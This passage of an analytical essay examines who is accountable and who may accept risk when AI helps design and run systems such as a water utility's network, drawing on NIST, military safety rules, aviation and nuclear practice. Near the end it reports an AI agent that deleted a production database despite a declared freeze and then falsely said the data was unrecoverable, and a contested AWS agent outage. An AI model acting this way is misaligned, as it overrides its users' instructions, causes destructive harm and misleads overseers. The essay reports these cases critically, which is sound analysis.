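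*Artificial Intelligence (AI) 101* (Longo, Shannon and colleagues, 2026), written for the Ontario Society of Professional Engineers, gives a more workable test for analysis that nobody can do by hand. Its example is an AI system that predicts how much fatigue life remains in a steel bridge. The engineer should find out what kinds of bridge and load the training data covered, compare the predictions with known inspection results, check the safety factors and state the answer as a range, none of which requires reproducing the prediction. The 80% figure would fail this test too, because the utility has no record of past intrusions to compare it with. The engineer could still seal the drawings, since the layout doesn't depend on that figure. But the general manager may have chosen the split because of it, and the seal would not cover that reason.

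AI is also commonly compared to junior staff. A senior engineer does not redo every calculation by a junior colleague, but has always had to do more than glance at the work. North Carolina tightened its rule in 2024, and the board's lawyer explained that it no longer mentions employees and now spells out the knowledge and control an engineer must have. He warned that engineers could not satisfy it just by hiring people and not supervising them adequately.

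A reviewer also learns where a particular junior tends to go wrong, and that knowledge may not carry over to AI. Longo and colleagues describe a trainee who asks a chatbot to adapt a standard specification to a new project. The senior engineer checks the project-specific parts and approves the document. The AI turns out to have altered a standard passage that should never change, and the client has to pay for a change order. The example is invented, but the senior engineer's method would have been sensible for a document edited by a person.

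Reviewing juniors' work also trains them to become reviewers. Longo and colleagues fear that if AI takes over the routine tasks, future engineers will keep full legal accountability for the work they seal but lose the skill that accountability requires. They suggest that juniors do some analysis by hand before using the AI tool.

### Disclosure, contracts and insurance

The altered specification is a good argument for disclosing AI use within a firm, whether or not the client is told. If the senior engineer had known that a chatbot had handled the whole file, she could have had a computer compare it with the original line by line in a few seconds. Longo and colleagues recommend labelling where AI was used in a document, treating its output as a recommendation for a person to approve, and logging the review. They concede that these measures limit how much a firm can automate.

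The ACEC Research Institute, which is linked to a US trade association of engineering firms, interviewed 21 people for its August 2026 study, including firm leaders, public owners of infrastructure, insurers, lawyers, licensing officials, software vendors and consultants. They agreed that the engineer remains responsible however the work gets done. The institute chose them for their experience and doesn't present their agreement as representative of the profession.

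Interviewees generally thought that firms should document the engineer's judgment, including which assumptions she accepted or rejected, but need not keep every exchange with an AI. The North Carolina board, however, wants comprehensive records of data inputs, processing methods, assessments of the AI tool and validation procedures, so a firm that followed only the interviewees' advice could fall short of what the board wants.

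NSPE's ethics board did not find a duty to disclose the use of AI, but a contract may create one. Public owners told the institute that they cared about the quality of the work and had little interest in whether AI helped produce it. But a couple of interviewees had seen owners add contract clauses on acceptable uses of AI, confidentiality, disclosure or prior approval. The utility could add similar clauses when it hires a consultant, and could ask the consultant in particular which parts of a design nobody has checked by another method.

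Professional liability insurance covers a firm against claims that its negligent work caused a loss. The insurers and lawyers in the study said that AI errors become a liability when engineers rely on them without proper review. A firm might also one day have to explain why it did not use AI to check a design. The institute advises firms to reassess their cover periodically as they use more AI. Longo and colleagues suggest that following a Canadian standard on AI risk management could lower premiums, but they give no figures. Without data on claims or prices, it is hard to say whether insurers reward careful review.

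Longo and colleagues also write that those who build an AI system and those who deploy it often share liability for its errors. An engineer can still be fully accountable for the work he or she seals, because a licensing board can discipline the engineer for the whole failure even where a court would divide the damages.

### Architects without a seal

Most software and security architects hold no engineering licence. At the water utility, an engineer would normally seal the drawings for a new concrete tank but not the decision about which computers can reach the chlorine pumps. The NCEES definition of engineering seems broad enough to cover that decision, since it includes the design of systems that could affect public safety. But many states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's plant or products from licensing, and software developed largely outside the licensing system.

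New rules on AI tend to follow the same boundary. *NJ Panel Advances Bill Creating AI Rules For Licensed Pros* (Woolston, 2026) describes a New Jersey bill, advanced in May 2026, that would create a model policy on generative AI for licensed professionals. Most of the developers in the Microsoft survey wanted people to keep making security-critical decisions, but no board could discipline these developers for handing those decisions to AI.

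To close the gap, NSPE argues that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the standards of engineering licensure. There is a reasonable case for such a rule, though NSPE speaks for licensed engineers, who would gain work and standing from it. NSPE's *The Engineer’s Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), by the engineer Steve Yates, recounts an accident at an Australian coal mine in 2023. Self-driving trucks lost contact with their central system, and an excavator operator climbed out of his cab during the outage. The connection came back as he was returning, and a truck reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. Yates asks what authority governed the truck's return to driving itself. An engineer who had to seal the design would have had a strong personal reason to ask that beforehand.

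A licence also gives its holder duties that an employer can't cancel. Training slides from NCDOT (2026), North Carolina's transport department, summarise one of them: an engineer whose judgment is overruled in a way that endangers the public must notify the employer, the client and regulatory agencies, among others, of the possible consequences. An unlicensed architect who objects to leaving the controllers exposed has no such duty under a licence, so the objection may go no further than the manager.

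One argument against licensing is that boards judge engineers against accepted practice, and much of that practice doesn't exist yet for AI in control systems. Yates himself notes that current functional safety standards were not written with AI in mind, and that no published international standard covers how to govern an AI system that has lost its network connection. An exam might therefore test the wrong things. A seal also applies to a drawing on a given date, whereas firewall rules can change every week. Engineer A already had a licence, and demand for licensing has been weak. NCEES introduced a software engineering licensing exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it.

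Named sign-off is an alternative that is easier to introduce. The organisation requires a particular person to sign each major architecture decision and state what he or she checked, and gives that person the right to refuse. The utility could start next week without waiting for a legislature. But the signatory would not have a duty to anyone outside the organisation, because a manager could replace a signatory who refuses without having to explain the decision to a board.

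Named sign-off seems right for most software, but a licence seems justified where a design error could injure people, as it could with the chlorine pumps. Under existing law, the utility could hire a licensed control systems engineer to seal the split. That engineer would have to be involved from when the analyst writes the AI's instructions, because someone who sees only the finished layout is not in responsible charge of it.

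## Who may accept the risk that remains?

An engineer's seal on the network split would cover the design, but not the decision to keep supplying water with whatever risk the design leaves. The US federal government has detailed rules on who may make this kind of decision for its own computer systems. They are set out in the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which federal agencies must follow and anyone else may use. In its seven steps, an agency prepares, categorises the system by the harm its failure could do, selects protections (controls), implements them, assesses them, authorises the system and then monitors it.

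The decision to accept or refuse the residual risk comes at the authorize step. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), a short web guide, states that this step provides accountability by requiring a senior official to determine whether the risk of operating the system is acceptable.

### From the package to the signature

A control assessor tests whether the controls are in place and work as intended, and reports how serious any deficiencies are. The system owner, who is responsible for building and running the system, then assembles an authorization package. Its main parts are an executive summary, the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports, and a plan of action and milestones. The plan of action lists what the owner will correct and when, and any decision to leave a deficiency uncorrected should have a stated reason.

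The package goes to the authorizing official, the senior government official who accepts the system's risk and permits it to operate. This official may appoint a designated representative to handle the daily work. NIST divides the authorize step into five tasks:

| Task | Who is responsible | May the representative do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble the package | System owner | Not the official's task |
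| Determine how large the risk is | Authorizing official | Yes |
| Choose a response, such as correcting a weakness | Authorizing official | Yes, except for accepting the risk |
| Decide whether the risk is acceptable, and sign | Authorizing official | No |
| Report the decision and any serious weaknesses | Authorizing official | Yes |

The representative can act for the official in everything except making the authorization decision and signing the document that records it. NIST states that acceptance of risk "cannot be delegated to other officials within the organization". The official remains accountable for whatever the representative does.

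The rule makes sense because authorizing officials usually control the system's budget or run the service that depends on it, so they can pay for a fix or do without the system. A security analyst who accepted the risk on their behalf could do neither. NIST also expects the official to weigh security against the agency's mission, which an analyst may know little about.

The head of an agency can appoint many authorizing officials, each for a different group of systems, but those officials can't delegate the role further. If an official leaves, the successor has to review the current documents and sign a new or updated decision that explicitly accepts the risk.

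Federal authorizing officials must be government personnel, which rules out contractors and, on any ordinary reading, AI systems. But software can do much of the work before an official signs. NIST says it aims to automate every component of the authorization package, and it allows automated tools to generate assessment reports and recommend fixes. For systems whose failure would cause moderate or high harm, whoever produces and analyses the monitoring information must meet the agency's independence requirements, whether they work by hand or with software. An agency that used one AI model both to write the security plan and to assess it would probably struggle to show that independence.

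The official can refuse to authorise the system or can authorise it, usually until a fixed date and on stated conditions. If the system is already running, refusal halts all activity. Conditions such as fewer users, shorter hours or closer monitoring give the official an option between refusal and unrestricted approval.

The water utility could handle the postponed patch in the same way. The operations director would receive the analyst's case for delay, a separate check that the vulnerability exists in the installed version, and a plan with the shutdown date. The director's acceptance would expire on day 90. Until then, it could require staff to keep the supervisory server disconnected from the office network. It could also require the director to review the decision immediately if attackers began exploiting the vulnerability elsewhere.

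### Should a bigger risk need a more senior signature?

Under the NIST rules, one official accepts all the residual risk of a system, whether large or small. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, instead leaves Defense Department instructions to define who may accept each risk. Its current text, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), covers hazards in both hardware and software. Slides from an Air Force briefing, published by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2015), quote the instruction then in force. A program manager could accept low and medium risks. Serious risks went to a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, and high risks went to the component acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a whole military service or agency.

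The military rules also give the people exposed a say. According to 2012 slides from NDIA, a representative of the users had to agree formally to any serious or high risk before the program exposed anyone to it. This representative had to be of equal rank to the person accepting the risk. An acceptance was valid only for a given configuration and operating environment, so one hazard might need several acceptances over the years.

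ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, has a looser rule, which does not specify the rank of whoever accepts the risk. The organisation must identify a risk owner for each risk, meaning a person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage it. The owner must approve the plan for treating the risk and accept the risk that remains.

| Rules | Who accepts | Effect of a larger risk |
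|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | The system's authorizing official | Same official, though more people may advise |
| MIL-STD-882E with Defense Department instructions | A manager or executive whose rank depends on the risk level | A more senior person accepts, and users must agree |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The owner of that risk | Whatever the organisation has decided |

Unlike the NIST arrangement, the military one spares senior officials from deciding on small risks. Its weakness is that the risk rating determines who decides. A program manager keeps the decision if they rate a hazard as medium, but it passes to an executive if they rate it as serious. If an AI system does the rating, its estimate determines whether an executive hears of the hazard. Someone other than the person who would keep the decision should therefore check the rating.

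A combination would suit the utility. The operations director could accept risks that threaten only money or convenience, up to some limit. The general manager would decide whether to accept any risk that could injure people, such as an intruder changing the chlorine dose. The utility could also ask a local public health officer to agree, since no one else represents customers in the decision.

### A 2% chance of losing $10 million

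Suppose the utility has split its network and asks the AI reviewer what risk remains. The AI puts the yearly chance of a $10 million failure at 2%, with a range of 0.5% to 6%. A full fix, with new controllers and round-the-clock monitoring, would remove the risk for $250,000 a year. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the size of the loss:

| Yearly chance | Expected loss per year | Net result of buying the fix | Chance of a failure within ten years |
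|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $50,000 | $200,000 worse | 5% |
| 2% | $200,000 | $50,000 worse | 18% |
| 6% | $600,000 | $350,000 better | 46% |

The last column assumes that the chance stays the same each year and that the years are independent. On the central estimate, the fix costs more than it saves, so a manager who looked only at the middle row would accept the risk.

That conclusion could easily change, because the fix pays for itself once the yearly chance exceeds 2.5%, which is well inside the AI's range. If 2% is the most likely value, the average may be higher, because the range extends much further above 2% than below it. With a weight of one quarter on the low figure, one half on the middle figure and one quarter on the high figure, the average chance is 2.625%. The expected loss is then $262,500, and the fix is worth buying. The manager should ask whether the 2% is the most likely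 value or the average, and what evidence supports the 6%.

Even if the 2% were known exactly, someone would still have to decide whether to accept the risk. The loss averages $200,000 a year, but in any given year the utility will lose either nothing or $10 million from this failure. A company with 50 similar plants could expect about one such failure a year and budget for it, unless a shared flaw made the plants fail together. A single town's utility might have to borrow or raise its prices.

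Economists often represent this aversion to large losses by valuing money by its logarithm, so that losing half of what you have hurts equally whatever you started with. For an organisation with W million dollars to draw on, the most it should pay each year to remove the risk is then:

W − W^0.98 × (W − 10)^0.02

If the organisation has $100 million to draw on, this comes to about $210,000, so it should accept the risk. If it has $12 million, this comes to about $422,000, so it should buy the fix. The AI's estimate is the same in both cases. The logarithm is only one possible choice, and nobody can determine the right degree of caution from the network logs.

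The decision also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose $4 million of the loss would fall on the utility in repairs and fines, and $6 million on customers through illness and closed businesses. The utility's expected loss is then only $80,000 a year, and even at the top of the AI's range it is $240,000, still less than the cost of the fix. A manager who counted only the utility's losses would therefore accept the risk, however uncertain the estimate was. NIST requires federal officials to consider harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well. In a private company, directors' legal duties may also limit the risks its executives can accept.

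The manager could also buy part of the fix now and set a date to reconsider the rest. For example, if better monitoring alone cost $60,000 a year and halved the chance to 1%, it would reduce the expected loss by $100,000 on the central estimate.

The AI's estimates can still help determine who should decide. The 2012 edition of MIL-STD-882E classes a loss of $10 million or more as catastrophic, the same category as a death. A catastrophic hazard is rated high risk if it has at least a one in a thousand chance of occurring over the equipment's life. The AI's whole range, from 0.5% to 6% a year, is above that threshold. Under the military rules, the decision would therefore go to the most senior person who can accept risk, whichever figure was right.

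### The cost of waiting for a signature

Senior officials are scarce, and people can remain exposed to the problem a system was meant to solve while it waits for approval. In *Outpaced*, Carroll (2026) argues that the US military's authorization process is itself an operational risk. She is a Space Force major and wrote the paper as a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

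Carroll cites a former intelligence officer who said on a podcast that he firmly believed civilians had died because software fixes were awaiting authorization. She herself writes only that the deaths may have been preventable. She also cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 federal projects, in which authorization took up to 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for login credentials or access to portals. At least one program at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, encountered officials with backlogs of over a year.

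These figures show that long delays happen, but not how common they are. The 36 months is a maximum, and the survey came from a firm that sells such assessments. Carroll looked for baseline data in public and internal government sources and found none, even for the total time an authorization takes. Program managers measure the delay from the contract award, whereas authorizing officials measure it from the arrival of a complete package, so their figures can differ widely even when both are accurate.

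Her account of the incentives is convincing even without such data. An authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a few staff. The official could be blamed for a breach after approving a system, but has faced no comparable penalty for delaying approval. Some programs respond by looking for an official who demands less paperwork. Congress has started to change these incentives. Section 1521 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the military to set deadlines and appeal procedures, and to justify delays in writing. It does not cover the intelligence agencies' authorizing officials, whose approval many military systems also need.

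### Continuous authorization and the Pentagon's construct

One response to delay is to replace reauthorization every few years with what NIST calls ongoing authorization. The system must first pass a complete review, and the agency must have a working programme to monitor the system's controls. The authorizing official then drops the expiry date and reviews the risk at a set frequency, or sooner if prompted by an event such as a newly discovered vulnerability or a major change to the system. The official must still understand and accept the risk each time, but the agency may decide how formally the official acknowledges it.

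The military version is continuous authorization to operate. In 2018 Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained approval for its process of building and testing software, so updates produced by that process needed no new authorization. The Department of Defense issued department-wide criteria in 2024. To qualify, a system needs continuous monitoring, active cyber defence and a development process with security checks built in. Carroll points out that continuous authorization speeds up updates after the first authorization but does little to make the first one easier to get.

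In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a broader reform, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. Its acting chief information officer (CIO), Katie Arrington, had pushed to replace the existing framework, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. The reform has ten principles, including automation, a focus on critical controls, and reciprocity, in which officials reuse one another's assessments. The DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* presents automation partly as a way of "reducing human error".

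A one-page chart, the DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, divides a system's life into five phases and matches them to the NIST steps:

| Phase | NIST steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorize, select | The team sets security requirements |
| Build | Implement | Developers meet the requirements and start feeding data to monitoring |
| Test | Assess | Testers look for vulnerabilities, with penetration tests for high-risk systems |
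| Onboard | Authorize | A cybersecurity service provider reviews the risk and connects the system fully or partially |
| Operations | Monitor | Dashboards and alerts track risk, and a watch officer decides on disconnection |

The chart omits the authorizing official, but that doesn't mean the role has gone, because the chart is a summary and still includes the authorize step. However, it describes a risk review by a service provider at the point where NIST requires a signature. Any detailed rules should specify whether that review informs the official's decision or replaces it.

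In July 2026 the online library of the DoD CIO still listed Instruction 8510.01, which applies the older Risk Management Framework to the department's systems. Carroll wrote in August that the new construct was too recent to judge how well it was working. She expects it to help cloud software that fits the military's existing shared services, but doubts that it will do as much for new commercial products or for equipment such as drones.

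### AI testers and reusable approvals

Carroll makes five recommendations, three of which would change AI's role in risk acceptance. The first is continuous AI red teaming. A red team attacks a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Once a system met a short list of critical controls, AI agents would attack it repeatedly and without warning throughout its life. Their findings would replace working through the hundreds of remaining controls as a checklist. Programs would have to budget for this, and the current compliance staff would retrain to supervise and audit the AI.

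Her AI reciprocity agent would handle the reuse of assessments. At present, staff who want to reuse an assessment must find it, request access and copy it into a new package by hand, and the copy soon goes out of date. The agent would monitor the government's repositories and collect new assessments. If one revealed a vulnerability in a cloud service, the agent would pass it to the AI red team of each system that used the service, and each team would check whether the vulnerability mattered for its system.

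She also proposes automatic reciprocity for defined classes of system. A valid authorization from any military or intelligence official would let every service use the system immediately, as long as it met the critical controls. Systems on a "no list" would still need separate approval, but officials would have to argue for adding a system to the list.

Carroll acknowledges that an agent with access to vulnerability reports from across the government would be an attractive target for spies. She also acknowledges that AI testers could be wrong, and that the staff supervising them could defer to them too readily or stop thinking for themselves. She wants a joint task force to govern the reciprocity agent, with unit names disguised in shared data and people checking what leaves the system. She would limit the first trial to low-impact, unclassified systems and permanently exclude nuclear command,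 control and communications from the agent. Her suggested "no list" also includes those nuclear systems, along with nuclear submarines, next-generation piloted fighters and old systems that nobody has modernised.

She responds to the worry about AI errors by arguing that the present process already accepts a great deal of risk. Few assessors understand all of the latest software, the threats to it, the mission and the paperwork, and some have demanded documents about physical hardware for systems that run in the cloud. This is a fair criticism of the checklist, but it doesn't show that AI red teams would do better, and the paper reports no trial that compares the two.

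The evidence on delay also fits her less ambitious recommendations better than the AI ones. By her own analysis, a disproportionate share of the time for a first authorization goes on finding the right official, getting access to the forms and learning which controls that official cares about. A faster tester would not shorten any of that. Publishing each official's remit and critical controls, as she also recommends, probably would, and it could begin without any new technology. (Her remaining recommendation is a standard machine-readable format for the documents.)

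Red teams and reciprocity agents only supply analysis, so they would not change the authorizing official's power, but automatic reciprocity would. NIST's rules already let an organisation rely on another's package by issuing an authorization to use. The organisation's own official must review the package, consider how the organisation's circumstances differ, and accept the risk. NIST also allows a single authorization for identical copies of a system in a defined environment, alongside controls for each site. Carroll's proposal would go further by removing the second official's decision for systems that may face different conditions.

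Carroll herself observes that a technology can be insecure in one setting and acceptable in another. Suppose an Air Force official approves a drone system for use inside a guarded base, and an Army unit takes it to the front, where the enemy could capture a drone. The Air Force official did not consider that risk, and no one consulted the Army official. Carroll expects continuous testing to show both officials any new risk, but the Army would already be using the system by then. The "no list" could prevent this only if it excluded uses as well as types of equipment.

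### When does a threshold accept the risk?

The utility could face the same problem on a smaller scale. Its operations director may get tired of signing for every late patch and let software approve the minor ones. How the director writes the approval rule determines whether the software is accepting risk.

One version of the rule might let the software approve a delay of up to 14 days if the server is disconnected from the office network and no attacks on the vulnerability are known. The software only has to check facts that a person could also check. The director can picture the worst case in advance and has accepted that class of risk by signing the rule. Each delay is pre-authorised, much like a payment under a standing order at a bank.

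Another version of the rule might approve any risk with an expected loss of $200,000 a year or less, so the AI's estimate would determine which risks pass. The 2% chance of losing $10 million would pass, and a 2.1% chance would go to the director, although the AI's own range extends to 6%. The director has accepted whatever the AI rates as small enough, rather than any particular risk, so in practice the AI is accepting the risk even though a person signed the rule.

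A limit on each risk also doesn't limit the total. Ten separate risks like the one in the example would each pass, but together they would carry an expected loss of $2 million a year and, if they were independent, an 18% chance of at least one $10 million failure in any year. No one would have accepted that combined risk. NIST warns that even human authorizing officials may take too narrow a view of the risks to the whole organisation, and it assigns a separate risk executive to look across all of them. Software that approves risks one at a time needs a cap on their total for the same reason.

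NIST's text is not entirely clear about automation. It mentions in passing that a reporting tool may convey the terms of an authorization "as part of an automated authorization decision". The same passage keeps the authorizing official responsible for explicitly understanding and accepting the risk, so the phrase probably refers to how the decision is delivered. NIST's thresholds also work in the opposite way to the director's rule, since crossing one triggers an immediate review by the official. An agency could still blur the difference by making the official's acknowledgement so informal that a month of silence counted as acceptance.

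If a failure follows an automatic approval, whoever signed the threshold accepted the risk, provided they had the authority to accept every risk it let through. They also accepted the chance that the AI would misjudge a risk, and the document they signed should say so. It should also give the largest single loss and the largest total that the software may approve, the conditions under which the approval lapses, and the date the rule expires. A successor should have to sign it again, as a new authorizing official would. If an engineer just typed the threshold into a settings page, the utility is operating with a risk that nobody with the necessary authority has accepted.

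## Who holds authority while the system is running?

The utility can take a week to find the right person to sign for a late patch, but it has to act much faster when a pump fails at night or an intrusion alarm goes off. Authority over a running system therefore has to lie with someone on duty, or with a machine acting on an approval that someone gave earlier, as in the automatic cut of remote access.

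### What the guidance for operational technology asks

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies holds people responsible for functional safety and warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. The agencies say that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, mainly because they can produce plausible but false information. They also note that engineers usually build some randomness into the models, so the same input can give different answers.

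Models have improved a lot since then, so false information is probably a weaker reason now. The randomness is harder to dismiss, because engineers test a safety function before they rely on it, and a test of the chlorine cut-off is much less useful if the cut-off might respond differently next time.

The guidance allows for AI in the plant. It describes predictive models running close to the equipment and language models working mostly on the business side, where they use data exported from the control network. At the utility, a small predictive model might flag a worn pump while a language model in the office summarises maintenance reports.

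Normal change management can handle AI that only makes recommendations, but some AI alters control logic, the program that determines when a controller opens a valve or starts a pump. For such AI, the agencies suggest intervention points, where the software must stop and wait for a person. A safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the equipment's state can trigger one. For example, an AI system that adjusts chlorine dosing might make small corrections alone but wait for the operator if the dose would leave an agreed range or if two sensors gave conflicting readings.

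An intervention point only works if somebody is available to intervene. The utility has one operator at night, who may be dealing with a burst main. If the AI waits for an answer while the chlorine level falls, the delay could do harm. Each intervention point therefore needs a default for when nobody answers, and someone has to choose it in advance.

The agencies also say that owners should set the level of performance below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and that staff should keep the skills to run it that way. Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from an operator's. The guidance is voluntary, but nuclear power and aviation have binding rules that name the person in charge.

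### Reactor operators and pilots

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators individually. Under its rules, only a licensed operator, or a trainee under supervision, may handle the controls that directly change a reactor's power. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Others may use equipment that could indirectly affect the reactor's power only with the operator's knowledge and consent.

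The consent rule would suit the utility well. Its security team may have good reasons to disconnect part of the network, but the person at the control desk knows whether a technician is halfway through a remote repair.

The US Federal Aviation Administration makes one person, the pilot in command, both "directly responsible for, and … the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Pilots must normally follow air traffic controllers' instructions, but in an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may break any of the flight rules as far as necessary. The pilot may have to explain this in writing afterwards.

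The nuclear rules contain a similar exception. A plant may depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would obviously provide it. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first. So in both fields the person on the spot can set aside rules that more senior people wrote. Software that enforces rules could unintentionally remove that power, for example if the utility's firewall blocked an emergency connection because nobody had logged a repair.

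The regulators' work on AI has left these roles in place. The NRC's AI strategic plan for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 describes possible levels of autonomy, from AI that gives people insight to machines that decide without human intervention. The NRC expects the higher levels to need closer scrutiny, but the plan doesn't change who needs a licence. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety advises against treating AI as a person, partly because that makes it unclear who is responsible. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, mainly for systems that assist people or work alongside them.

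A water utility can't copy all of this. An airliner has two pilots in the cockpit and a reactor has a staffed control room, but several of the utility's pumping stations are empty at night. US states certify water operators, and under federal guidelines a certified operator should be available on every shift, but "available" can mean reachable by phone. An operator who is twenty minutes from a screen can have the authority to decide but be unable to use it in time.

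### Protection systems that act before anyone can

Some decisions must be made faster than even an operator watching the screen can act. When a high-voltage power line develops a fault, protective relays detect it and circuit breakers disconnect the line, often within a tenth of a second. A person needs roughly twice as long just to press a button when they are expecting to do so. Requiring a human to approve every action would make this protection useless.

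Nuclear reactors have a similar arrangement. If certain measurements cross their limits, the protection system starts to shut the reactor down without operator approval. A design standard incorporated in the NRC's rules requires the protective sequence to finish once it has started, and requires a deliberate act by an operator to return the system to normal. Operators are also free to start a shutdown by hand, but they have much less freedom to stop one.

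The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is a good argument for that asymmetry. Emergency cooling pumps started automatically after a valve stuck open. The operators, who could override the pumps, misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water and cut the flow back. This made the accident much worse, and part of the core melted.

These protection systems are simple and thoroughly tested, so their record is weak evidence on whether an AI system should have the same freedom. They do show that "a human always decides" was never an accurate description of how people run dangerous equipment, because engineers set the limits beforehand and the machine then acted on them. The asymmetry is also harder to apply where no action is clearly the safe one, as when deciding whether to cut remote access.

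### The collision over Überlingen

Two aircraft about to collide have no safe state to fall back on either, because they can't stop. Most airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If one comes dangerously close, TCAS issues an order to climb or descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend.

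On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were flying at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss air traffic control company Skyguide managed the airspace from Zurich. One controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled his main telephone lines and part of his warning equipment. He was late to notice that the two planes were in danger of colliding.

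About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller ordered the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the contradiction, but the controller repeated his order and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft, many of them children.

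German investigators found that the controller had acted too late and that the Tupolev's crew had followed his instructions instead of the TCAS order. They also blamed the international and national instructions on TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operations manual, which gave priority to the controller's instructions and described TCAS as an additional aid. A similar conflict between a controller's instructions and TCAS had nearly caused a collision over Japan 17 months earlier.

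The controller's order to descend would probably have separated the Tupolev from the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS order to climb would probably have done so if both crews had followed TCAS. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller could not have resolved the conflict by using his authority more firmly, because his screen didn't show him what TCAS had ordered.

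The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, clarified its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must follow a TCAS order immediately, even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller is also no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others that the manoeuvre affects.

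The pilot keeps final authority over the aircraft, but the rule sets in advance which advice to follow. TCAS takes priority because it has fresher information about one narrow problem and because the other aircraft has a matching order, so the rule does not show that machines should overrule people in general. TCAS does not detect weather or a fire on board, so the exception for danger to the aircraft is important.

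### Approving an action in advance

The TCAS rule has the main parts of a pre-authorised action, although in most aircraft a pilot still carries out the manoeuvre. (Airbus has offered an autopilot that flies it since 2009.) The utility's automatic cut would need the same parts:

| Part | Collision avoidance | Automatic cut of remote access |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Another aircraft will soon come too close | An intrusion alarm fires |
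| Permitted action | Climb or descend | Close remote connections |
| Limit | Vertical movement only | Pumps and chlorine dosing carry on |
| End | TCAS announces that the conflict is over | The night operator restores access after a check |
| Who may refuse | The pilot, if obeying would endanger the aircraft | The night operator, if someone needs access for an urgent repair |
| Who approved it | Aviation regulators | The operations director |

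The utility's trigger is much less reliable than that of TCAS. TCAS measures distance and height, and regulators have tested its logic against large numbers of simulated encounters. An intrusion alarm classifies behaviour, and a technician who logs in from a hotel at midnight can look a lot like an attacker. CISA and its partners advise owners to compare the number of false alarms they expect with the number of real events, because false alarms can far outnumber real events when those are rare.

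Suppose technicians and attackers together open 2,000 remote sessions a year, of which two are hostile. The alarm catches 90% of hostile sessions and wrongly fires on 1% of honest ones. The expected number of cuts per year is then:

- real intrusions: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- false alarms: 1,998 × 0.01 = about 20

Roughly eleven of every twelve cuts would therefore be mistakes, even though only about 1% of honest sessions trigger the alarm. The automatic cut may still be justified if interruptions are short, because an intruder at the chlorine controls could do far more harm. If only the day shift can restore access and each false alarm blocks it for eight hours, the utility loses about 160 hours of remote access a year. If the night operator can check and restore it in ten minutes, the utility loses a little over three hours. Giving the night operator authority to restore access could therefore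 help more than improving the detector.

The operator would need a quick way to check who is asking for access, such as phoning the technician on a number already on file. Otherwise, under pressure to get a pump working, the operator could restore access to an attacker.

The operations director's approval should also cover only the detector that the utility tested. If the supplier replaces the model behind the alarm, the 1% figure may no longer hold. CISA and its partners warn that a model may also become less accurate over time as the plant changes, even without an update. A sensible approval would lapse when the supplier changes the model or when false alarms exceed a stated number per month.

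### AI agents with access to live systems

Software companies have already let AI agents change production systems, the live systems that customers use, sometimes with bad results. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, the agent's login permissions mattered more than its instructions.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. By SaaStr's account, the agent had direct access to the production database because Replit used a single database for testing and live data. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it himself.

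There was little dispute about fault. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it "should never be possible". SaaStr conceded that its team had never imagined that the test and live databases were the same. Replit then separated the two, restricted the agent to the test database by default, improved the restore function and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. The separation seems the more important change because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

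The second case, at Amazon's cloud division AWS in December 2025, is more contested. The Financial Times, citing four Amazon employees, reported that the company's coding agent Kiro had caused an outage. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the agent decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used, and the outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the event was "extremely limited", affecting one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it.

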